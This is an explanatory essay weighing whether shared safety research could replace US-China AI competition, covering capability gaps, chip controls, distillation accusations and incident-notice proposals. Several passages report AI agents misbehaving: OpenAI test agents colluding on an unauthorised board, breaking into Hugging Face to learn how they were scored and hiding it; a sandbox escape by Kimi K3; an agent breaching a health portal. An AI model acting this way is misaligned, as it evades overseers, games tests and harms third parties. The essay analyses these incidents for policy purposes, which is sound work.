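# Can shared safety research replace AI competition between the United States and China?

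## What the question means and where the competition stands

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government wants its own country to be ahead. They also worry about some of the same dangers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists attacks on infrastructure, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that escape their owners' control. These common dangers give the two countries a reason to work together on prevention. Some people hope for more and think joint or shared safety research could replace the competition. Whether it could depends a good deal on what "replace" means.

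Within ten days in November 2026, the US and Chinese governments moved towards both cooperation and confrontation on AI. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry responded the next day with "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping still met in Shenzhen, and on 20 November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. Nobody had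 given any details of these guardrails, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

A government can, without contradiction, want its rival to have fewer chips and also want it to test whatever it builds with them, but wanting both does not replace competition.

### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was in the spring of 2026. *Capability* means what a system can do, whether or not it is safe. Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, gives an example in *Open-weight models*, its running collection of findings. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

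*Safety knowledge* covers the research results, test methods, incident reports and engineering practices that make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used such knowledge when it tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, on tasks that included hacking. CAISI judged that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it remained well behind the best closed US models. (Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, while developers of closed models keep them and sell access.) The test method is safety knowledge. The result also shows how far a competitor has progressed, which suggests why safety knowledge may be hard to separate from knowledge of competitors' capabilities.

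*Export controls* are legal limits on selling or renting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to another country. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the 16 November rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", requires a data centre anywhere in the world to get a US licence before it supplies large amounts of advanced computing power to a Chinese company.

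*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of joint effort. In *coordination*, parties acknowledge shared viewpoints or agree to pursue common goals, but each does so independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about how to develop AI but undertook no joint work. In *collaboration*, parties pursue a shared goal jointly, as the US and UK AI safety institutes did when they ran a testing exercise together. *Cooperation* covers both, though Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars use these terms differently. If American and Chinese officials described their test methods to each other and then tested their own models separately, they would be coordinating. Testing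 one model together would be collaboration, and each side would learn much more about the other.

### Three degrees of "replace"

The weakest sense of "replace" is *parallel sharing*, in which the two countries pass safety knowledge to each other but compete as hard as before. Bessent took this position in November, insisting that cooperation on military safeguards would stop neither country from pursuing a technological advantage, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Parallel sharing does not replace competition, but it may still be worth having. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials believe safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

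*Sharing with limits* goes further, because the two sides also accept restrictions on the competition, such as a test that every model must pass before release, a ceiling on some kinds of training, or a ban on some military use. Such restrictions require verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is complying. One November understanding leans in this direction. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control. A binding rule to that effect would be a limit, but for now the understanding is coordination on a principle. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's word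 for AI) notes that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

The strongest sense is *joint development*, in which the two countries build the most advanced systems in a common programme instead of rival ones. The nearest parallel that Bucknall and colleagues mention is ITER, a fusion energy project in which rival powers share the costs and the technical problems. They add in a footnote that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. A joint AI programme between states could face the same problem, since it would end the race only if the firms outside it also stopped competing.

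People often argue past each other here because they have different degrees of cooperation in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". That counts heavily against joint development and the more ambitious limits, but not against parallel sharing. Chan also thought Trump had more room to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead.

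### Who competes, and at what

The leading American firms building AI models are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the leading Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that American companies spend heavily on computing power in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, while Chinese companies put more of their effort into efficiency, adoption and physical products. When the piece appeared, four American companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and Chinese firms were further along with AI phones and humanoid robots. The difference is one of emphasis, since the commentary grants that Chinese companies are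 also rushing to build world-class general models and that DeepSeek's founder talks about general intelligence.

The two governments compete over chips and the rules for selling them. The US Commerce Department restricts exports, and the Chinese government limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to favour domestic chipmakers, even after Washington had relaxed its own controls on it. Much is at stake in these rules. Before the November restrictions, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*.

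Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make military decisions faster than its adversaries can.

### How large the gap is

The most direct comparison of the two countries' models comes from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the top of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

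For 2026 there is a close substitute, a comparison of open-weight and closed models that Epoch AI published on 29 May. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or eight points on the index. "Not clearly better" is a lenient standard, since the open-weight model had to beat the older leader in only 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When the open-weight model had to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

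This comparison is between open-weight and closed models, not between China and the United States, but it is relevant to the two countries because most of China's leading models are open-weight and most of America's are closed. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, compared with 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's analysts also give two reasons why the estimate of four months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so those models have no public scores.

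Two organisations have measured the lag in hacking ability separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Those release dates imply a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. On 16 October, Epoch's cyber index gave a slightly longer lag, with GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. Because the two organisations use different tests, these results don't establish that the gap widened over the summer. Both figures also exclude all other skills and any model that a Chinese firm or the Chinese army has not released.

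A lag of months can show up as a small difference in score. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, close to parity, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026). Kimi K2.6 scored only about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later, yet by Epoch's count the best open-weight models of that period trailed the closed ones by four months on average.

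A lag of four to seven months seems a fair estimate for 2026, though the known biases suggest that the true figure is longer. This lag measures only tested performance, not how many chips each country has, how widely people use its models, or how well its army uses them. It also does not show how much Chinese firms could do alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported "distillation" attacks, in which another developer trains its own model on their models' outputs, but Brookings' commentary treats this as only part of the explanation for Chinese performance.

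The lag also matters for safety because it is roughly the time defenders have between when a closed model can first do something dangerous and when anyone can download a model that does it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning on this point and adds that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open-weight models.

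### Why a race is thought dangerous

A race, in the sense that worries people, is a contest in which each side speeds up, and may take less care, because it fears the other will get there first. A careful developer may delay a model's release to test it, fix the problems it finds, test again, and give others time to strengthen their defences, but its rival keeps working during the delay.

Suppose the leader is five months ahead and thorough testing and repair takes three months. If only the leader does this work, its lead shrinks to two months. If the work takes six months, it falls behind. The leader also cannot be sure that its lead is really five months, because the rival may have something unreleased, and that uncertainty is a reason to spend less time making the model safe. The follower reasons in much the same way and also hopes to catch up. If both took the three months, the lead would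 still be five months and both models would be safer, but neither wants to be the only one to wait. The harm from a hasty release may also fall abroad, in which case the developer that hurried bears only part of it.

When Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Liao sees a military version of this problem, in which commanders under wartime pressure come to rely on a machine's recommendations because nobody has settled in advance which decisions people must make.

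This reasoning has three weaknesses. First, safety work does not always slow a developer down. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, as safety work that also improved performance. Second, a long lead might give a developer time to be careful. Third, an American laboratory may cut its testing short because it fears another American laboratory, in which case an agreement with Beijing would not slow it down.

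People who weigh these points differently reach four views. The first is that the United States should stay ahead and share little, because a long lead gives it time to be careful and sharing could shorten that lead. The second is that the two countries should keep competing over capability but share safety knowledge, because some accidents would hurt both countries no matter which one caused them. The third is that joint work and agreed limits should replace the race, because the race itself is the main danger. The fourth is that "the United States" and "China" are the wrong units, because the firms, ministries and armed forces inside each country want different things and no single actor can call off the race.

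## The case for staying ahead and sharing little

The Trump administration called its AI action plan of July 2025 "Winning the AI Race", and many people in Washington think winning should come before any joint work with China. They argue that advanced AI brings military and economic power, so it matters which country has the best systems. In their view, Washington cannot trust Beijing to hold back if American firms do. A lead gives those firms time to be careful and gives American defenders better tools, while joint research would offer Chinese firms and spies a way to close the gap. Even talks are risky, because Beijing may use them to win concessions or stall.

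These claims are not equally strong, and someone who accepts the one about power need not accept the one about joint research.

### What is at stake

Bessent put the claim about power most starkly, saying in September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that AI could create superpowers. Senator Jim Banks called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and military one, as Quaggin reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026).

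For Bessent to be right, a lead in models would have to turn into national power quickly and then last. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, doubts that it would. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he said that the power lies in spreading AI through an economy. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, which the United States rolled out widely while relying on equipment made elsewhere. He also thinks Americans often use the word "race" to justify policies after the fact. Bessent's remarks seem to have had a domestic audience, since The Straits Times linked them to Americans' complaints about data centres near their homes.

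An American lead of several months has not stopped China from competing, so it isn't obvious why a Chinese lead of the same length would stop the United States. Bessent's defenders could answer that a small lead may widen by itself once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. That is possible, and the strong claim depends on it. A weaker claim, that the country with the better models has a real advantage in attacking and defending computer networks, doesn't depend on it and is reason enough for a government to want the lead.

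### Whether China would hold back

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said in September that China had already refused to slow down and that nobody could check a promise from Beijing. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Seth Center has more direct experience, because he led the American delegation at the two governments' 2024 AI talks in Geneva. In a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said the Americans took the talks seriously while the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage. He suspects Beijing may now see an opening to let the United States agonise over safety while Chinese firms keep selling their models around the world.

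This is one participant's account, and Center describes Geneva as a wasted opportunity, not a concession by Washington. He also thinks that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that China's leaders talk about them a little more openly, and that having several capable models has given the country confidence. Sacks's point about verification is a strong argument against an agreement to slow down, which one side could secretly break. It matters less for sharing, because a laboratory that receives a test method can check whether it works.

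Chris McGuire led US AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that nearly every US-Russian agreement limiting a strategic weapon came when the two sides were roughly equal and kept them equal. The SALT II, START and New START treaties, for example, gave both sides the same limit on the missiles and bombers that deliver nuclear weapons.

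The most significant exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. McGuire says the Soviets accepted these terms because their leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had decided that the country could not afford to continue the arms race. China has made no such decision about AI. McGuire puts the American lead at six months to a year, somewhat more than the tests suggest, and says Beijing still believes it can overtake the United States. He therefore wants Washington to convince Beijing that it cannot catch up before expecting a deal.

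McGuire gives a good reason not to expect a treaty on AI development soon. But his examples all come from one rivalry and concern limits on weapons, whereas a shared test method limits neither side. Another problem with his plan is that Washington would have less reason to accept limits on its own firms if China could no longer catch up. The 1987 treaty suggests that Washington might still sign, but on terms that favoured the United States, and Beijing would know that while deciding whether to give up.

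### What a lead is good for

On 20 November Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Folha de Pernambuco's fuller account of the interview, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, reports him as saying that every AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models.

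That last claim is wrong. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA reported. A longer lead over China would not have prevented either incident.

The reasoning about defence is better than the claim about attacks. A bank with access to the strongest model can look for flaws in its own software before a criminal with a weaker one finds them. The Treasury has begun to organise this kind of work. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told Congress that his department started assessing AI risks with large financial institutions in March and later included smaller ones. He said a scheme called Project Gold Eagle collects what they learn.

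A developer that uses its lead to test for longer can also help defenders by giving banks and hospitals access before everyone else. But someone has to be willing to give up part of the lead, and Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States. A lead does not make anyone more careful if they are unwilling to use any of it for testing.

### Espionage and the dispute over distillation

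Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opposed an AI dialogue with China in May because he thought it would probably involve the theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Banks and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a bill that month. It would stop federally funded institutions from doing joint research, writing papers, sharing data or exchanging staff with organisations on US restricted lists, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Push Bill to Block China from Accessing American Research Funds*. The bill leaves room for joint safety research because it covers only listed organisations and allows waivers for national security, science and public health.

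The main evidence for this fear in AI is distillation. The term once had a narrower meaning, in which one model learned to match another's probabilities for each possible answer. Today it usually means collecting a stronger model's answers through a paid service and training a weaker model to produce similar ones, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

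In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*.

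On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said the six firms now accused had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round the American companies' ban on Chinese customers. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way.

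Parts of the advisory are less well supported than its tone suggests. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But by their own account R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the dates as given don't fit. They also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese firms' work, but the number of answers a firm collects does not show how much of its model's ability came from those answers.

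China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. In most of its statement, quoted at length in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry defends distillation as a normal practice and accuses Washington of double standards, since American firms also train on the outputs of Chinese models. The American company Thinking Machines did use data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But this was legal because Kimi is an open model, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude forbid equivalent use. The ministry's reply also doesn't address the fake accounts.

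Large-scale copying probably happened, although the detailed evidence comes from a competitor and a rival government. How much it helped is less certain. A researcher's essay, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), argues that a stronger model's answers are useful for getting a new model started on reasoning but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly argues that losing access would set some laboratories back for a while, the independent ones more than the big technology companies.

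The firms allegedly did this copying through ordinary customer accounts, so refusing to do joint safety research would not have stopped them. The episode does suggest that some Chinese firms will break an agreement when the reward is large enough, and researchers on joint projects could see things that customers can't, such as unreleased models and training methods. That is a reason to choose joint projects carefully, but the distillation cases don't show how much information a given project would leak.

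### The same argument from Beijing

Chinese officials make a version of this argument from the side that is behind. They present American controls as containment, an attempt to hold China down. In its statement on distillation, the commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking technological hegemony and a monopoly over computing power. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development but also for continued chip restrictions on China. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to the Associated Press.

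It is then easy to suspect that the leading country writes safety rules to protect its lead. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said before the September summit that real talks could begin only once the United States had shown that such rules bound its own companies equally. The suspicion is reasonable for chip restrictions, which apply to one side, but less convincing for a limit on the most powerful models, which would bind the leading country first.

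Chinese officials usually conclude that China must rely on itself. After a White House official accused Moonshot in July of copying an Anthropic model, the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "self-reliance", as Gokce reported in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (2026). In September, a ministry spokeswoman gave much the same answer to the agencies' accusation, though she said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

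This is too simple as a description of the past if even part of the distillation evidence is right, but it makes more sense as a policy, and American controls have strengthened the case for it. Kyle Chan said on the Brookings podcast that the controls are slowing Chinese laboratories in the near term but also give Beijing a reason to build a chip industry that needs nothing from abroad. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200 chips while it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

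China's official position differs from the American one in that it objects to restrictions the United States imposes or designs, not to sharing. Chinese firms give away many of their best models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry offered talks on the basis of equality in the same statement that threatened countermeasures over distillation.

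### Both sides cannot be ahead

Most of the Americans who hold this view want some contact with China. Bessent has promoted the incident channel, McGuire thinks dialogue could build confidence, and Center would look for narrow national security risks that the two governments could work on together. Republican senator James Lankford supported the administration's plan for talks. So these Americans already accept some parallel sharing, but they want less of it than its advocates do.

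The worry about dangerous Chinese models is also a reason to share more. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. A better American model may help defend against misuse of Kimi, but it does not make Kimi more likely to refuse such requests.

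More fundamentally, the advice works for only one country. If losing the race would be as disastrous as Bessent says, an official in Beijing has the same reason to speed up, and if both governments follow the advice, they create the race that puts whoever tests carefully at a disadvantage. Bessent would reply that the cases differ because it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Someone can consistently hold that only the United States should lead, but the plan then depends on China trying to catch up and failing.

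The case for staying ahead also depends on the size of the lead. If an American developer with a five-month lead spends three months on safety work and its Chinese competitors do not, its lead shrinks to two months. If it does the same for its next generation of models, it falls a month behind, unless it works faster in between to make up time. A lead of several years would allow that much safety work for many generations, but McGuire estimates the lead at one year at most, and the longest that Edelman mentioned was 18 months.

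## The case for competing while sharing safety knowledge

An AI accident in one country can do damage in the other, so each country gains when its rival's systems are safer, even if the rivalry continues. People who hold this view want the two countries to share safety knowledge while they compete, which doesn't require either government to trust the other or stop trying to win.

The harm can spread through deliberate misuse as well as accidents. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Criminals anywhere could then use either country's models against a third party. The damage can also spread through trade. MacCarthy and Schonander pointed out in Tech Policy Press that a cyberattack halting Chinese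 manufacturing would affect the whole world.

Chinese systems have begun to misbehave in some of the same ways as American ones. During a cybersecurity test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, according to Mint's *AI race*. DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a recent paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has nevertheless wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that Americans are debating. If it is not, that is a reason to share sooner. Chinese models trail American ones by several months, so Chinese developers could learn from an American accident before their own models can repeat it.

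### What a safer rival is worth

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each year there is a 2% chance of an accident in the rival country that would do your country 100 units of harm. Your expected loss is 2 units a year. If sharing your safety knowledge cuts the chance to 1%, your expected loss falls to 1 unit a year. Sharing is worthwhile if it sets you back in the competition by less than the 1 unit a year it saves.

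The benefit of sharing is the reduction in the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do to you, and both numbers are open to dispute. If an accident would do you 100 units of harm and the rival's use of your research would make it one percentage point less likely, sharing is worth one unit when the rival is certain to use it and a quarter of a unit when the chance is one in four. If the harm would be 10,000 units, the same one-point reduction is worth 100 units, and you could accept a large strategic loss. People who fear a catastrophe and people who expect a series of damaging but limited accidents can therefore agree on the reasoning and disagree about nearly every proposal. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

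The example also leaves out the rival's own losses from the accident. If those would be 300 units, your help is worth 3 units a year to the rival and only 1 to you, and a government that cares mainly about the gap between the two countries may refuse to give it. The government doesn't have to be very hostile, because the benefit disappears if it counts each unit the rival gains as a third of a unit lost.

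Governments do seem to reason like this. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations, the two countries' shared worries about AI have rarely led to practical cooperation because each side first asks whether a proposal would help the other. The shared-harm argument is sound for a government that mostly wants to protect its own people, but much weaker for one that agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

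### Who wants this, and what they propose

Jason Matheny, who became president of the American research institute RAND in 2022, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and the United States shared information about such locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same precedent to ask how Washington could engage with Beijing without spreading technology. The comparison is appealing because a lock makes a rival's weapon less likely to go off by mistake without making it more powerful. But the nuclear locks already existed when the United States shared information about them, and nobody has yet built an equivalent for AI.

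At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior scientists from China and Western countries issue consensus statements. In their first, from Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, they called for coordinated safety research and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they added "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The scientists therefore support sharing safety research but also want limits on AI systems.

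Liu Chong's proposal fits the view more closely. In September 2026, soon after Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel, he argued that the two countries should start by agreeing on how to describe AI risks. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Choi Heon-kyu of the South Korean news agency Newspim summarised the proposal in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, based on a South China Morning Post report.

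Liu wants terms and standards that officials, companies and researchers in the United States and China understand in the same way. These would cover when a system's independence becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training because the risk has grown. He sees no need for the two countries to adopt the same industrial policy or to share core technology or model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. He doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and unsafe while the technology is changing so fast, so he wants the response to adjust as the risk changes.

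His last question goes beyond vocabulary, because two governments that agree on when training should stop have nearly agreed on a limit. Liu's proposal is also not neutral between the two countries. He wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, on the grounds that most of their best models are closed, and he wants mature safety tools to become public goods. An American official may also hesitate over a plan from an institute tied to China's main civilian intelligence service, though that link makes Liu less likely to be a lone academic whom Beijing would disown.

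Other proposals are similar to his. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that talks cannot end the rivalry but can manage common risks and keep competition from turning into a crisis. Bessent, who wants the American lead to last, said in November that the two countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

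### What to share, from least to most sensitive

Sharing terms for AI risks reveals less than sharing other safety knowledge, and the two countries already have many terms in common. McGlynn, Ding and their co-authors (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about reliability. More recent Chinese guidance has moved closer to American laboratories' concerns. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, names the risks of models deceiving their evaluators, breaking out of test environments or improving themselves, as Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express). Similar terms can still have different meanings, and an official who receives an urgent message about a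 "loss of control" needs to know what the sender means by it.

Incident notices are more sensitive because they reveal to a rival that a company lost control of a system, along with some indication of what that system can do. Supporters of these notices disagree about what should trigger one. Kyle Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested the lower bar of an agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission.

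A good test of whether a model can break into a bank helps its developer decide whether to release it, but the developer can also use the test to measure progress towards a better hacking tool. Sharing how to run a test safely carries less of this risk than sharing the test questions, and Bessent has so far spoken only of exchanging "best practices".

Mitigation techniques make a model behave better or keep it contained. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its agents, and blocking their internet access. These techniques probably lower the chance of an accident more directly than anything earlier in the list. They can also make a product more useful, since customers will give more work to an agent they trust. Sharing a technique that raises a rival's sales is a strategic disadvantage, even if the technique contains no secret. The safety benefit is also smaller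 for open-weight models, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

Joint experiments are the most sensitive, since each team would see how the other builds its systems and where it gets stuck. But this order is only a rough guide, because a notice about an accident with a secret model could reveal more than a year of joint experiments on an old one.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, keeps to the less sensitive part of this range. It proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information on risks and domestic rules, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something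 practical from attending. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, offers similar advice in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. He would begin with limited, verifiable risks that neither country wants, because there is less room for cooperation if every discussion of safety becomes one about relative advantage.

### Publishing to everyone or telling one rival

A developer can share safety knowledge by publishing it or by passing it privately to a rival. Publishing needs no treaty or meeting, reaches developers in third countries, and lets outside researchers find mistakes in the work. Much of this publishing already happens. The number of frontier AI safety papers Chinese researchers produce each month grew by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column.

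Some knowledge becomes useless or dangerous once everyone has it. If a laboratory publishes its test questions, they may end up in the training data of the next model, which will then pass without being any safer. A public warning about a software flaw helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. This kind of material is better shared privately, and either side can stop sending it if it gets nothing in return. But senators could more easily object to a confidential briefing than to a paper anyone can download, because the briefing gives Chinese officials information that most American companies don't have.

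Publishing by default therefore makes sense, with the private exchange kept for incident notices, unfixed flaws and the most dangerous tests. This also makes the official talks less important than they seem, because much of the sharing can continue if the talks collapse.

### If the Hugging Face agents had broken into a Chinese company

The break-in at Hugging Face shows what a notice would involve. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and each agent was supposed to work separately. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in its August investigation that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July, and they seem to have done it mainly to find out how the test was scored.

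Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Suppose the agents had chosen ModelScope, the model library run by the Chinese company Alibaba. A useful notice to Chinese defenders would include when the attack began, which internet addresses it came from, which systems the agents had entered, what they had copied or changed, and whether any agents were still active. It would list the stolen passwords and access keys that Alibaba should cancel. It would state that the attack came from a company's test and that no American agency had ordered it, and name an engineer whom the Chinese side could call.

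OpenAI would have to inform the US government, and an American agency would then contact its Chinese counterpart. Triolo expects each side to need technical staff for this, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. If an incident involved the systems that control nuclear weapons, Melanie Sisson of Brookings would want the message to reach both countries' leaders quickly.

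OpenAI could leave out the model's parameters, its training methods, the test questions and the agents' full records, since Alibaba would need none of these to clean up its network. The hardest decision would be whether to explain how the agents escaped. That explanation would do the most to help Chinese laboratories prevent a similar escape, but it would also reveal the weak points in OpenAI's defences. OpenAI could omit it from the first notice and discuss it with Alibaba in a later review, after fixing them.

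Better drafting would not have let OpenAI send an accurate notice before 20 July, a week after the attack ended, because until then it did not know that it was responsible. In the meantime, Chinese investigators would have been looking at a large attack from an American source during a period of high tension. They would have needed a way to ask Washington about it, so the channel has to carry questions as well as warnings.

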